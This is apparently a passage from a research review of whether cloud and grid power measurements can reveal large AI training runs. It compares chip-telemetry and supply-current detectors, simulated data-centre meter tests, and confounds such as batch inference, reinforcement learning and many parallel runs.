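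The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. That rate is per 30-second window, so it doesn't measure the share of customers a provider would wrongly suspect. Training made up 62% of the runs, so a detector that labelled every run as training would have been right about most of them.

Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs as something else. They present the 98.2% as a baseline without disguise, but it covers 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so it mixes ordinary and disguised training. The forest's training data also usually included other examples of the same disguises.

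Another of their results is more relevant to a provider with honest customers. They fitted a forest to ordinary jobs only, leaving out one job at a time, and it classified the missing job correctly 97.6% of the time on average. A forest fitted to eight types of chip was also more than 99% accurate on the ninth. But when Rahman and Tajdari fitted one to a single type of consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%, so a provider would need examples from a range of hardware.

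All these results come from nine signals together, so they don't show how well power draw alone would work. In the version of the detector that Rahman and Tajdari would deploy, one forest separates AI from other work, and a second separates training from inference. The second uses the shape and rhythm of the readings. Rahman and Tajdari withhold the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from it, because a high reading may reflect only a particular chip or model. It therefore doesn't directly use the average power draw, the easiest figure for a provider to get.

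One reading per second is also too slow to follow the dip at each parameter update, so the forest must have relied on slower patterns. Longer windows barely improved accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and no higher than 99% with windows of up to two minutes.

Rahman and Tajdari made one comparison between the chip's power counter and an outside meter. They plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and logged both readings during 49 jobs. In the ordinary jobs, power at the wall rose by 0.97 W for each additional watt on the chip's counter, with a typical error of 38 W. An outside meter can therefore follow the power draw of a single chip reasonably well. But they used the plug's readings only to check the counter, not as input to the detector.

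### The current in the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cables powering one H200 and recorded the current about ten million times a second. They avoided the chip's own counters because an operator who controls the software could falsify them.

The probe responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles a second, so it misses the average draw. An ordinary electricity meter does roughly the reverse, recording average draw but missing rapid fluctuations.

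They made 930 recordings of five seconds each. These covered 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, doing inference and three kinds of training:

- Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters of an existing model.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest alone.
- Gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several batches before each update.

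They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying data, multiplying matrices and sitting idle.

Gargiulo and Kulp's random forest correctly labelled 97% of the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. They always tested it on models they had left out when fitting it. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time. They also report an F1 score of 0.955. F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its labels that are right. They averaged it over the three classes with equal weight, so results on training, the largest class, count no more than results on either of the others.

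When Gargiulo and Kulp thinned the recordings to 38,000 readings a second, the detector's accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%, so it didn't need such a fast probe. Nearly all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200. But 38,000 readings a second is still far more than the one a second that Rahman and Tajdari took, so the experiment gives no reason to expect similar accuracy from a slow power meter.

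Inference in this test consisted only of reading prompts, in batches of the same size as in training. This kind of inference ought to look most like training, so 97% is a good result. But the design also made the task easier, because each recording contained one job running in a continuous loop, and Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording included at least one complete update. If a run goes longer than five seconds between updates, some recordings of it will miss the update, which is the event that makes training easiest to recognise.

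### Comparing the current with declared work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026), who also led the study of energy per operation on the A100, fitted a detector without any examples of AI training. An operator declares what a chip will do, a verifier records the chip doing it, and the detector later flags anything that looks different from that recording.

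Kimpson used the same kind of probe on an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. The AI jobs all used one language model with 168 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. A window unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work.

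The detector flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those in which Kimpson had disguised the training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

Kimpson also ran the detector continuously through the test day. It raised an alarm whenever it had flagged three of the last five windows. The day included 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference. Kimpson counted all of them as detected, though a quarter began while an earlier alarm was still on. The median delay for a new alarm was three seconds.

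The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The detector raised no alarms while the chip was generating text, but that period was too short to rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour. The test day included no declared prompt reading. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the detector would raise false alarms on a busy inference server.

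The method also depends heavily on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the detector flagged all prompt reading. A verifier would notice that mistake, but another was harder to notice. Kimpson fitted the detector to text generation only, but included idle recordings when setting the threshold. The idle recordings scored so high that they raised the threshold above the scores for training. The detector then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have had no sign that it had failed.

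A short recording also went out of date quickly. Kimpson fitted a simpler detector to samples from about four minutes of text generation. It flagged 11% of the rest of that run, but 29% of text generation on other days.

An alarm from this kind of detector means that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged every window of a run that computed updates and discarded them, so the model never learned anything. An ordinary cloud provider would first have to get its customer to declare the work, and each change to the customer's models or software would require new recordings.

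### How well a detector transfers

Kimpson also tested whether Gargiulo and Kulp's method would work on new recordings. Kimpson fitted one random forest to only the ordinary recordings in their published data, and a second to those plus their recordings of disguised training. The table shows how many windows of Kimpson's own recordings each forest labelled as training.

| Kimpson's recordings | Forest fitted to ordinary recordings | Forest also fitted to disguised training |
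|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Text generation | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt reading | 2.4% | 100% |

The results for training and text generation are encouraging, especially since Gargiulo and Kulp's data contains no text generation. But the forest that was also given examples of disguised training misclassified every window of prompt reading as training, even though all of its examples of language-model inference were prompt reading. Kimpson points out that a verifier could not have predicted these results from anything about either forest.

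The problem doesn't seem to come only from learning about disguises. Kimpson made 300 new recordings following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, on the same chip and probe as the main experiment, and fitted a forest to them. That forest also flagged all of the prompt reading.

The evidence here is thin. The prompt reading came from a single run of one small model. Kimpson reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, compared with their 97%. Some of the errors may come from differences in how the two studies filtered and sampled the current, but a provider would face far bigger differences because its customers choose their own models, software and batch sizes. Gargiulo and Kulp measured their 97% accuracy on unseen models that they ran in the same way on the same equipment.

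### From one chip to a rented cluster

The customer drawing 30 MW may have more than 28,000 H100s, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, as did Kimpson, and Rahman and Tajdari used servers with up to eight chips.

Training could look either more or less distinctive on a large cluster than on a single chip. A chip that trains a whole model alone has to update every parameter. In a large run, the chips can divide the parameters among them, so each has less to update and the dip may be shorter. But exchanging results between chips adds pauses and bursts of activity that a single chip doesn't have.

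Rahman and Tajdari found some evidence that training on several chips is easier to recognise. Their detector recognised at least 99.6% of windows from disguised training on several chips, even when it had not learned from that disguise. They attribute this partly to traffic over direct links between the chips. But none of their nine counters measures that traffic, so the detector could only have detected it indirectly. Their runs also stayed within one server, whereas a frontier run depends on a network between thousands of servers.

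The inference in these experiments was simpler than what a commercial service runs. A chatbot handles requests from many people at once, so some of its chips read prompts while others generate text, and the mix keeps changing. Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't test such multi-user services. Gargiulo and Kulp left out text generation, and Kimpson ran only one small model. None of them tested a popular chatbot, the most obvious innocent explanation for the 30 MW.

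The training Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was also unlike a frontier run, because it all consisted of fine-tuning existing models with at most 21 billion parameters.

Training made up 62% of Rahman and Tajdari's runs and 55% of Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. Those shares may be far higher than a provider would find among its customers, and the share of training affects how likely a flag is to be right.

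The biggest gap is that the researchers had a sensor on every chip they studied, while a provider's existing meters combine the power of many chips. To measure each chip, a provider would need either tens of thousands of probes or access to chip counters that the customer often controls. If the chips are all working on one training run, their power dips may coincide and remain visible in the total, but dips from separate jobs will come at different times and tend to blur together. A meter that records only one average per minute would miss the dips in either case.

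None of the three studies measured the combined power of a large cluster. Copos and Peisert came closer by measuring a rack of 36 servers with a single sensor, but the servers had ordinary processors and ran known benchmark programs. Their software often confused programs that drew a steady current, even when only one program ran at a time. They imitated a rack shared by several programs by adding separate recordings together, and average accuracy fell as they added more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) deals with the power draw of a whole data centre, but all its power traces are simulated.

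## Simulated tests at the data-centre meter

A facility meter records only the total power drawn by thousands of chips, so most of the detail that researchers can measure on a single chip is lost. Changes that all the chips make at the same moment remain visible, including the rise and fall in power during a large training run as its chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether software could recognise training from this pattern. They used simulated recordings because they had none from a working data centre.

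### How power swings add up

Suppose N chips each raise and lower their power draw by the same amount. If they do so together, the total draw swings N times as much as one chip's. If they do so independently, rises in some chips mostly cancel falls in others, and the total typically fluctuates only √N times as much as one chip's.

The 30 MW customer may have about 28,600 H100s, each accounting for about 1.05 kW. If every chip's share fell by 30% at once, the total would drop by 9 MW. If changes of the same size happened independently, the total would typically fluctuate by about 53 kW, less than 0.2% of the customer's draw, because independent changes add up in proportion to the square root of the number of chips, which is about 169.

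A chatbot falls between these cases because the chips that run one copy of a model work in step, but separate copies don't. If each server of eight chips ran its own copy, the same calculation would give fluctuations of about 150 kW, still tiny compared with 9 MW. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, also expect smaller swings from inference because fewer servers work in step. Changes in user demand raise and lower the load on all the copies together, but mostly over hours rather than seconds.

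Training can produce a much stronger rhythm in power draw on a cluster than on a single chip, because chips in a cluster pause to exchange results. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, with no such pauses, the chip's draw of about 370 W varied by only a few watts in each cycle.

### Power swings in real training runs

Meta encountered large swings in power draw while training Llama 3.1, a family of open models with up to 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), tens of thousands of GPUs could raise or lower their power at the same time, changing the data centre's draw by "on the order of tens of megawatts". This happened when the GPUs waited for results to be exchanged or a copy of the model to be saved, and when the whole job started or stopped.

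Meta didn't publish a power recording or say how much each cause contributed. Meta trained its largest model on about 16,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 17 MW at 1.05 kW each. So a swing of tens of megawatts probably involved more chips than that, or a whole job starting or stopping. The swing doesn't show how deep the dip in each training cycle was.

The stops might themselves be useful evidence. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or almost nine a day, and a single failed GPU could force the entire job to restart. The run still spent over 90% of its time on useful training, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes. A meter that takes a reading every minute could record many of these stops, and a chatbot would not normally shut down completely several times a day. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test whether such stops could be used to recognise training.

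Estimates of how far power dips in each cycle vary widely. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes using batteries to smooth the swings, gives an almost instantaneous 80% drop in an H100's power when chips communicate. One of the load profiles in Krajacic and colleagues alternates between 50% and 100% of rated power once a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that each H100 falls from full power to idle, so the combined draw of 100,000 of them would swing by 66.7 MW.

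### The simulated data centre

Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who built it to study how AI data centres might destabilise the electricity grid. It generates the power draw of a training run as follows:

1. Each run has a cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.
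2. The draw stays high for 55 to 80% of each cycle while the chips compute. It then falls by about 30% while they exchange results.
3. The length of each cycle varies randomly by about 10%, and the two power levels vary by about 5%.

Kimpson and colleagues made the simulated cadence drift slowly and randomly, with a tendency to return to its original value. In a real run, every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Meta also found that the speed of its run varied by 1 to 2% over the day because warmer afternoons slowed the chips.

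Ko and Zhu didn't model inference, which they expected to be intermittent and to run in separate, lower-power facilities. That assumption wouldn't fit a chatbot drawing 30 MW, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own inference model. It combines a constant load at half of peak power with random fluctuations for text generation and short, randomly timed pulses for prompt reading. They reasoned that text generation has no lasting rhythm because the serving software keeps adding and removing requests.

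They chose the size of these fluctuations themselves and deliberately made them large. In the frequency range they searched, the simulated inference varies more than the training. A real service with many independent copies of a model should vary less than the simulated one, by the same square-root rule.

The simulated data centre splits its power 9:0.5:0.5 between the main job, a group of four small training runs and a group of four fine-tuning jobs. For the 30 MW customer, ignoring overhead, the main job would get 27 MW and each small job about 0.4 MW. A 30% dip in the main job would be about 8 MW, while an 80% dip in one fine-tuning job, as Ko and Zhu assume, would be only 0.3 MW.

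For comparison, Kimpson and colleagues simulated the same data centre with inference as the main job. This simulation still included the small training runs and fine-tuning jobs, so their software had to recognise a dominant training run rather than any training. The 9:0.5:0.5 ratio makes this easier. It comes from Ko and Zhu, who call it an "educated estimate" based on the growth of language models and conversations with data-centre developers.

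### Following a cadence that drifts

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. If a training run's power draw rose and fell at an almost constant rate, its spectrum would have a narrow peak, called a line, at that frequency. The simulated inference's power draw varies over a wide range of frequencies, and its spectrum has no such line.

The simplest test is to calculate one spectrum for the whole recording and look for a tall peak. But if the cadence drifts during the recording, the peak spreads out and may no longer be recognisable. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows the line as it moves:

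1. The software divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each.
2. It divides the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz into 23 narrow bands. In each frame, it compares the power in every band with the median for that frame.
3. It finds the best path through the frames, choosing one band in each.
4. It reports training if the path's score exceeds a threshold.

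The score of a path is

V = (S − M) ÷ 36

S is the sum, over all frames, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen band's power to the median. M is the total number of bands the path moves between frames. A band with ten times the median power adds 2.3 to S, while moving to the next band lowers the score by 1. A path can therefore follow a strong line as it drifts, but it scores poorly if it has to jump between random peaks.

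There are 23^36 possible paths, far too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path by building it up frame by frame.

Even a recording without a dominant training run has a best path, so the software needs a threshold for the path's score. Kimpson and colleagues set it so that 1% of the recordings with inference as the main job would exceed it. In one example, the best path through an inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

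### Detection rates

Kimpson and colleagues tested 200 five-minute recordings of each kind of data centre at each level of drift. The tracker found every training run when the typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. The simple test found 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz.

For a run that normally completes one cycle a second, a drift of 0.1 Hz changes the speed by about a tenth, which faulty hardware could plausibly cause. A drift of 1.5 Hz is far larger than an honest customer is likely to produce. The tracker's perfect scores at small drifts are therefore the ones that matter for ordinary training. If most real runs hold a steady rate for five minutes at a time, the simple test might work nearly as well as the tracker.

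The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. One percent of 200 recordings is only two, so the true rate on the same simulated workload could be 3% or more. The rate also applies to a single five-minute window, and a provider watching a customer for three months would have to combine about 26,000 windows.

Kimpson and colleagues also made an idealised test that used the average spectrum of both kinds of data centre, and it detected every run. The two simulated workloads were therefore completely distinguishable, so the tracker's few errors came from its own limitations. But real workloads might overlap more than simulated ones.

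A detected line indicates that a large synchronised job is running. It doesn't show how much computation the job has done, or which tenant is running it if several share the meter. A training run whose chips didn't wait for each other might not produce a line.

### How fast the meter must be

These results came from a simulated meter that took 20 instantaneous readings a second. Most real meters average the power over some period, which makes fast swings look smaller. If the averaging period is T seconds and the cadence is f, the fraction of the swing that remains is

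|sin(πfT) ÷ (πfT)|

The table applies this to an 8 MW swing at a cadence of 0.9 Hz.

| Averaging period | Share of the swing that remains | Apparent size of an 8 MW swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 5.6 MW |
| 1 second | 11% | 0.9 MW |
| 1 minute | At most 0.6% | Under 50 kW |
| 15 minutes | Under 0.04% | About 3 kW at most |

A one-second average covers nearly a whole cycle, so the high and low parts mostly cancel. A 15-minute average covers about 810 cycles and removes almost all of the rhythm. No analysis can recover it from the averages.

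A meter must also take more than two readings per cycle to show the cadence properly. In the tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker worked well with at least two readings a second and an averaging period of at most half a second. It found only 33% of runs with one reading a second, and 32% with 20 readings a second but a one-second averaging period.

Two readings a second may not be enough in practice. At that rate, a cadence above 1 Hz appears in the data at a false, lower frequency, where the simulated tracker could still find it. But many meters filter out such fast changes to prevent misleading readings, and a meter with this kind of filter would need to take about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

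The equipment between the chips and the meter can also absorb the swings, as batteries do. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that removed at least 90% of the signal around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45 and 63%.

Many existing meters are too slow. Utilities commonly bill large customers from 15-minute averages, and providers often store server and rack readings only every few seconds or minutes. A provider might therefore have to install a faster meter or change how an existing one stores its readings.

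Some instruments already on the electricity grid are fast enough. Phasor measurement units, which grid operators use to monitor voltage and current, typically report 30 or 60 times a second (Cheerla, 2026, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*). But they measure whole facilities or larger parts of the grid, and the data belongs to the grid company rather than the compute provider.

Concern about damage to the grid may make such data more common. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a US utility, limits a facility's power swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. Checking this limit requires measurements at the frequencies where a training cadence would appear. But the limit also gives the owners of very large clusters a reason to smooth their power draw, which would make the cadence harder to detect.

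*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) tests a method that uses the slower readings in grid control systems instead. The method calculates how much of the variation at several substations follows one shared pattern, and raises an alarm when that share stays unusually high. An alarm might reveal that several data centres are working together, but the method doesn't check for the cadence of a training run at a single site. The tests used a simulated grid with three AI data centres, so they don't supply the missing real measurements either.

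### How realistic the simulation is

Kimpson and colleagues used Ko and Zhu's model of training, which has some support from real data. Ko and Zhu based its parameters on published measurements, and its output resembles public power recordings. Researchers from Amazon Web Services and Meta also told Ko and Zhu that the model matched their own experience. However, Ko and Zhu couldn't compare it numerically with measurements from a whole data centre, because companies keep those private.

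Kimpson and colleagues didn't check their inference model against any measurements, which is a serious weakness because the false-alarm rate depends on that model. In their main tests, inference had no regular rhythm. When they simulated a service with regularly timed requests, three detectors other than the tracker, two of which used its score, labelled 100% of the recordings as training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that the tracker could also mistake such a service, or some other non-training jobs, for training.

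Existing measurements of inference don't show how the power draw of thousands of servers would vary together from second to second. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* is meant to help plan whole facilities, but its tests of a language model with 70 billion parameters used one server. The server's average draw levelled off at about 2.8 kW once it had roughly 325 prompts to process.

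A provider could set the threshold from its own recordings instead of simulated ones, but it would first need to know that the customer wasn't training at the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests getting correctly labelled examples through temporary access to the code, which an ordinary cloud customer might well refuse.

The assumed cadence may also be too fast for frontier training. Meta's figures for its largest Llama model make a rough check possible:

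1. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. With 405 billion parameters and 16 million tokens per batch, one cycle takes about 3.9 × 10^19 operations.
2. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, 16,000 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations a second.
3. Each cycle therefore lasts about six seconds, which is a cadence of about 0.16 Hz.

This frequency is well below 0.3 Hz, the lower limit of the tracker's search range. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens, which would give a cadence of about 0.65 Hz, and increased the batch size during training. The run could therefore have started inside the search range and later dropped below it.

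Other estimates also include slow cadences. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives cycles of one to ten seconds, and Krajacic and colleagues cite swings at 0.05 to 1 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues treat a cadence below the search range mainly as a way an operator might hide a run, though learning would be less efficient. Meta's batch sizes suggest that a frontier run could have such a cadence even if its operator were not trying to hide it.

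The tracker might still pick up such a run. A repeating signal that isn't a smooth wave also has weaker lines at multiples of its cadence, and some of those would fall inside the search range. The provider could also search lower frequencies using longer frames, which Kimpson and colleagues mention but didn't test.

A slow cadence would be easier to measure. At 0.16 Hz, a one-second average preserves about 96% of the swing, and one reading a second is enough to follow it. The minimum meter specification from the simulation may therefore be stricter than necessary for some of the largest runs, though nobody has shown how well the tracker would work on them.

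Cheerla describes the closest thing to a real test, a recording of about a year by Dominion, a Virginia utility. Dominion's phasor measurement units picked up power swings at about 0.40 Hz from data-centre load. The swings first looked like a grid stability problem, but Dominion's analysis attributed them to computing equipment switching regularly between higher and lower power. This supports the idea that a regular pattern in computing can still be detected outside the building.

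The oscillation doesn't show that the computing was AI training. Cheerla warns that it isn't always possible to tell from grid-side measurements why a facility's power changed. The frequency is also within the 0.31 to 0.45 Hz range in which Kimpson and colleagues saw a single A100's power controller oscillate. They expect the controllers of separate chips to be out of step, in which case their oscillations would mostly cancel in a large cluster.

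Without a record of which jobs were running, no one can calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate from Dominion's data. Cheerla's review of 160 documents found that almost all the research on these oscillations uses power profiles that are synthetic or derived from chip telemetry. Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to record training on multiple GPUs, but don't yet have the equipment.

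## Inference, other jobs and shared clusters that look like a training run

Dominion's recording did not include a list of the jobs behind the power swings. Microsoft's researchers knew which of the company's clusters trained language models and which served them to users, so their measurements allow a direct comparison of training and inference in commercial use.

### Power draw in working inference clusters

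*POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) compared each cluster's peak draw with its provisioned power, the amount Microsoft had set aside for it. Inference clusters peaked at up to 80% of that amount, and training clusters at about 90%. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) put the peaks at about 79% for inference and 97% for training.

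Individual inference servers reached full power. Each request began with a burst in power draw as the server processed the prompt. The burst usually lasted less than a second and often pushed the chips above their rated power. But bursts on separate servers rarely coincide, so the cluster as a whole draws less than full power.

These figures suggest a test that compares a customer's peak draw with its supply, but the result depends on how generously the provider sized the supply as well as on what the machines do. If the 30 MW customer never draws more than 30 MW, it would peak at 79% of a 38 MW supply, like Microsoft's inference clusters, or at 97% of a 31 MW supply, like the training clusters.

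The speed of the changes may be better evidence. The web page *training vs inference*, apparently quoting the 2024 study, reports that the draw of training clusters changed by up to 37.5% of provisioned power within two seconds, compared with up to 9% for inference clusters. On a 30 MW supply, those changes would be about 11 MW and 2.7 MW.

The two figures are evidence that variation in power draw can distinguish training from ordinary inference at cluster scale. But both are maximums, so they don't show how often a training cluster's draw changes by more than 9%. Patel and colleagues also measured the power draw of each row of racks only every two seconds, which is too slow to follow a pattern that repeats every second. Some of the largest changes may have come from whole jobs starting or stopping.

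*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* has newer measurements, from servers with four H100s each, and uses them to simulate a year at two sites. The 10 MW site runs training and fine-tuning jobs, with a job pattern from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The 1 MW site answers coding questions and chat messages, with a request pattern from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The table shows how far each site's peak draw exceeds its average.

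| Average share of servers in use | Peak ÷ average, training and fine-tuning | Peak ÷ average, inference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

From 40% upwards, the two sites are almost identical on this measure. The training site also peaked at a smaller share of its rated power than the inference site (73% against 80%), whereas Microsoft found the opposite. A provider therefore can't rely on average or peak power to tell training from inference.

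The daily cycle distinguishes inference from training less well than the textbook case suggests. Demand at the inference site rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., but this cycle faded as the site got busier, because the servers were at their limit for much of the day. The lack of a cycle is therefore only weak evidence of training. The training site also had a daily cycle, because people submit more jobs during working hours. A strong daily cycle is still good evidence against a single run that occupies the whole cluster for months, since such a run continues overnight.

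The simulation is limited because its training site ran thousands of small jobs a day rather than one frontier run, and its one-minute time steps hide any faster rhythm in power draw.

### Steady and rhythmic inference

Some inference, called batch inference, has no users waiting for it. A company might summarise an archive of documents, test a model on a large set of questions, or generate text to train another model on. The requests wait in a queue, so the chips always have work and the load can stay high and flat around the clock.

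A busy online inference service can also look like a training run. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, the power draw of a server answering a continuous stream of requests levelled off at about 2.8 kW once it received 25 prompts a second, roughly the same level as in batch mode. Demand beyond that rate made users wait longer but barely raised the power draw.

Long answers also tend to make the load steadier. On Microsoft's test servers, Patel and colleagues found that lengthening answers from 128 to 4,096 tokens made each request take longer but did not change its average or peak power. A service whose models write out long chains of reasoning therefore spends more time in the steady stage.

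Large services can also run the two stages of inference, reading prompts and generating text, on separate groups of servers. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes Blackwell hardware that only generates text as having a flat power draw below the chips' ceiling. Servers that only read prompts are harder to tell from servers running training.

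If prompt-reading servers always have a full queue and handle batches of similar size, each batch takes about the same time. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such servers, or a bulk test of a model, could repeat the same computation and data transfers regularly enough to resemble the rhythm of training.

*Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example of inference with a repeating power cycle, recorded on an AMD MI300X chip. The chip ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on the same task repeatedly, each time spending about one second reading prompts at high power and 2.2 seconds generating text at lower power. The cycle repeated at about 0.31 Hz, just inside the range that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches.

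One chip's rhythm has little effect on a 30 MW total. To produce a swing of several megawatts, thousands of servers would have to start their batches at the same moment, and in most batch jobs each server can start its next batch as soon as it is ready. The exception is software that hands out work in rounds and waits for every server to finish before starting the next round. Regular inference therefore seems more likely to cause errors with a meter on one rack than with a meter on a whole cluster. Kimpson and colleagues only simulated regular inference, however.

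Average power doesn't distinguish batch inference from training. Rapid variation probably does, unless the servers work in rounds.

### Reinforcement learning combines training and inference

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction that the provider is trying to draw. Developers use it after the initial training, for example to improve a model's reasoning. It repeats three stages:

1. The model generates many answers to a set of problems.
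2. A program or another model scores them.
3. A training step adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Generating the answers is inference, and it often takes most of the time. The table shows its share of the time in measurements from *History Rhymes* (2025), *RollPacker* (2025), *TAILROLL* (2026) and the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

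| Source | Type of run | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Maths, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| *RollPacker* | A language model scores the answers | 71% |
| *TAILROLL* | Answers up to 16,000 tokens | 62% |
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Long reasoning | 58% |
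| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Ordinary workload | 49% |

Generation's share of the total time depends on the task, the model and especially the length of the answers. Engineers are also working to reduce it. The method in *TAILROLL* cut generation time by a third, lowering its share from 62% to 53%.

Generation accounts for a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the running time. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the run trains once on every token it generates, generation is about a quarter of the total arithmetic. Generation takes longer because memory limits its speed, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains.

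The provider's estimate of the total computation can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose generation does a quarter of the operations but takes 70% of the time, and the chips reach 40% utilisation during the rest. Utilisation is then about 6% during generation and 16% on average. If power draw were the same in both stages, a run drawing 30 MW for 90 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A provider that assumed 40% utilisation throughout would estimate 8.8 × 10^25, two and a half times as many.

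The power draw of such a run might also cycle much more slowly than in ordinary training. In the *TAILROLL* measurement, one cycle took 52 minutes, including 32 minutes of generation. The draw should be lower during those 32 minutes and fall further towards the end, because chips that finish early wait for the longest answers. In *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation stage. A meter that takes one reading a minute could record this pattern, but the pattern is far too slow for a tracker that looks for cadences between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

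Newer systems may not have this slow pattern either. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that generate answers on one group of chips while another group trains on earlier answers. If generation takes 70% of the customer's 30 MW, only 9 MW goes to training. A 30% dip in training power would then lower the total by 2.7 MW, compared with 9 MW if all the chips were training together.

A dip of 2.7 MW may still be detectable. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, three detectors recognised every training run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. But a provider that correctly identifies most of a customer's load as inference cannot conclude that the customer isn't training, because the inference may be part of the training run.

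### One large run or many small ones

Even if the provider establishes that the customer's machines only trained models, it doesn't know whether they trained one large model or several smaller ones.

At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations on H100s use about 74 gigawatt-hours, as do ten runs of 10^25 operations each. The table compares three ways of using that energy at a constant average of 30 MW, assuming that each run's draw falls by 30% when its chips exchange results.

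| Arrangement | Chips per run | Length of each run | Total energy | Swing in total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^26 | 28,600 | 102 days | 74 GWh | 9 MW |
| Ten runs of 10^25, one after another | 28,600 | 10 days | 74 GWh | 9 MW |
| Ten runs of 10^25, side by side | 2,860 | 102 days | 74 GWh | About 2.8 MW |

Average power is the same in all three cases. When ten runs operate side by side, the power draw of each swings by 0.9 MW. If the swings are independent, their total is typically only about √10 times that, or 2.8 MW. If the swings also have different frequencies, a spectrum might show several weak lines instead of one strong one.

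Measurements support the assumption that swings within a single job add up in full. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* found that the typical variation in power while fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model grew in direct proportion to the number of servers, from 2 to 16. The same was true for training an image generator. But 16 servers is a tiny cluster by frontier standards, and some of the variation came from slower events, such as pauses to test the model.

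The size of a power swing doesn't reliably show the size of the run behind it, because the swing also depends on the percentage by which the run's power dips. A 12 MW run that dips by 30% and a 4.5 MW run that dips by 80% both produce a swing of 3.6 MW.

A series of runs is even harder to distinguish from a single large run, because it uses the same chips and can produce equally large power swings. The provider might notice a gap between runs every ten days, but a single run has gaps too. Meta's largest Llama run stopped almost nine times a day. A change in the cadence of the swings might mean the customer has started on a new model, but a change in batch size would also alter the cadence, and Meta changed its batch size partway through training.

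The distinction has legal consequences. Each of the ten smaller runs reaches the European threshold of 10^25, so the developer would have duties in all three cases. Only the single run reaches the former American threshold of 10^26.

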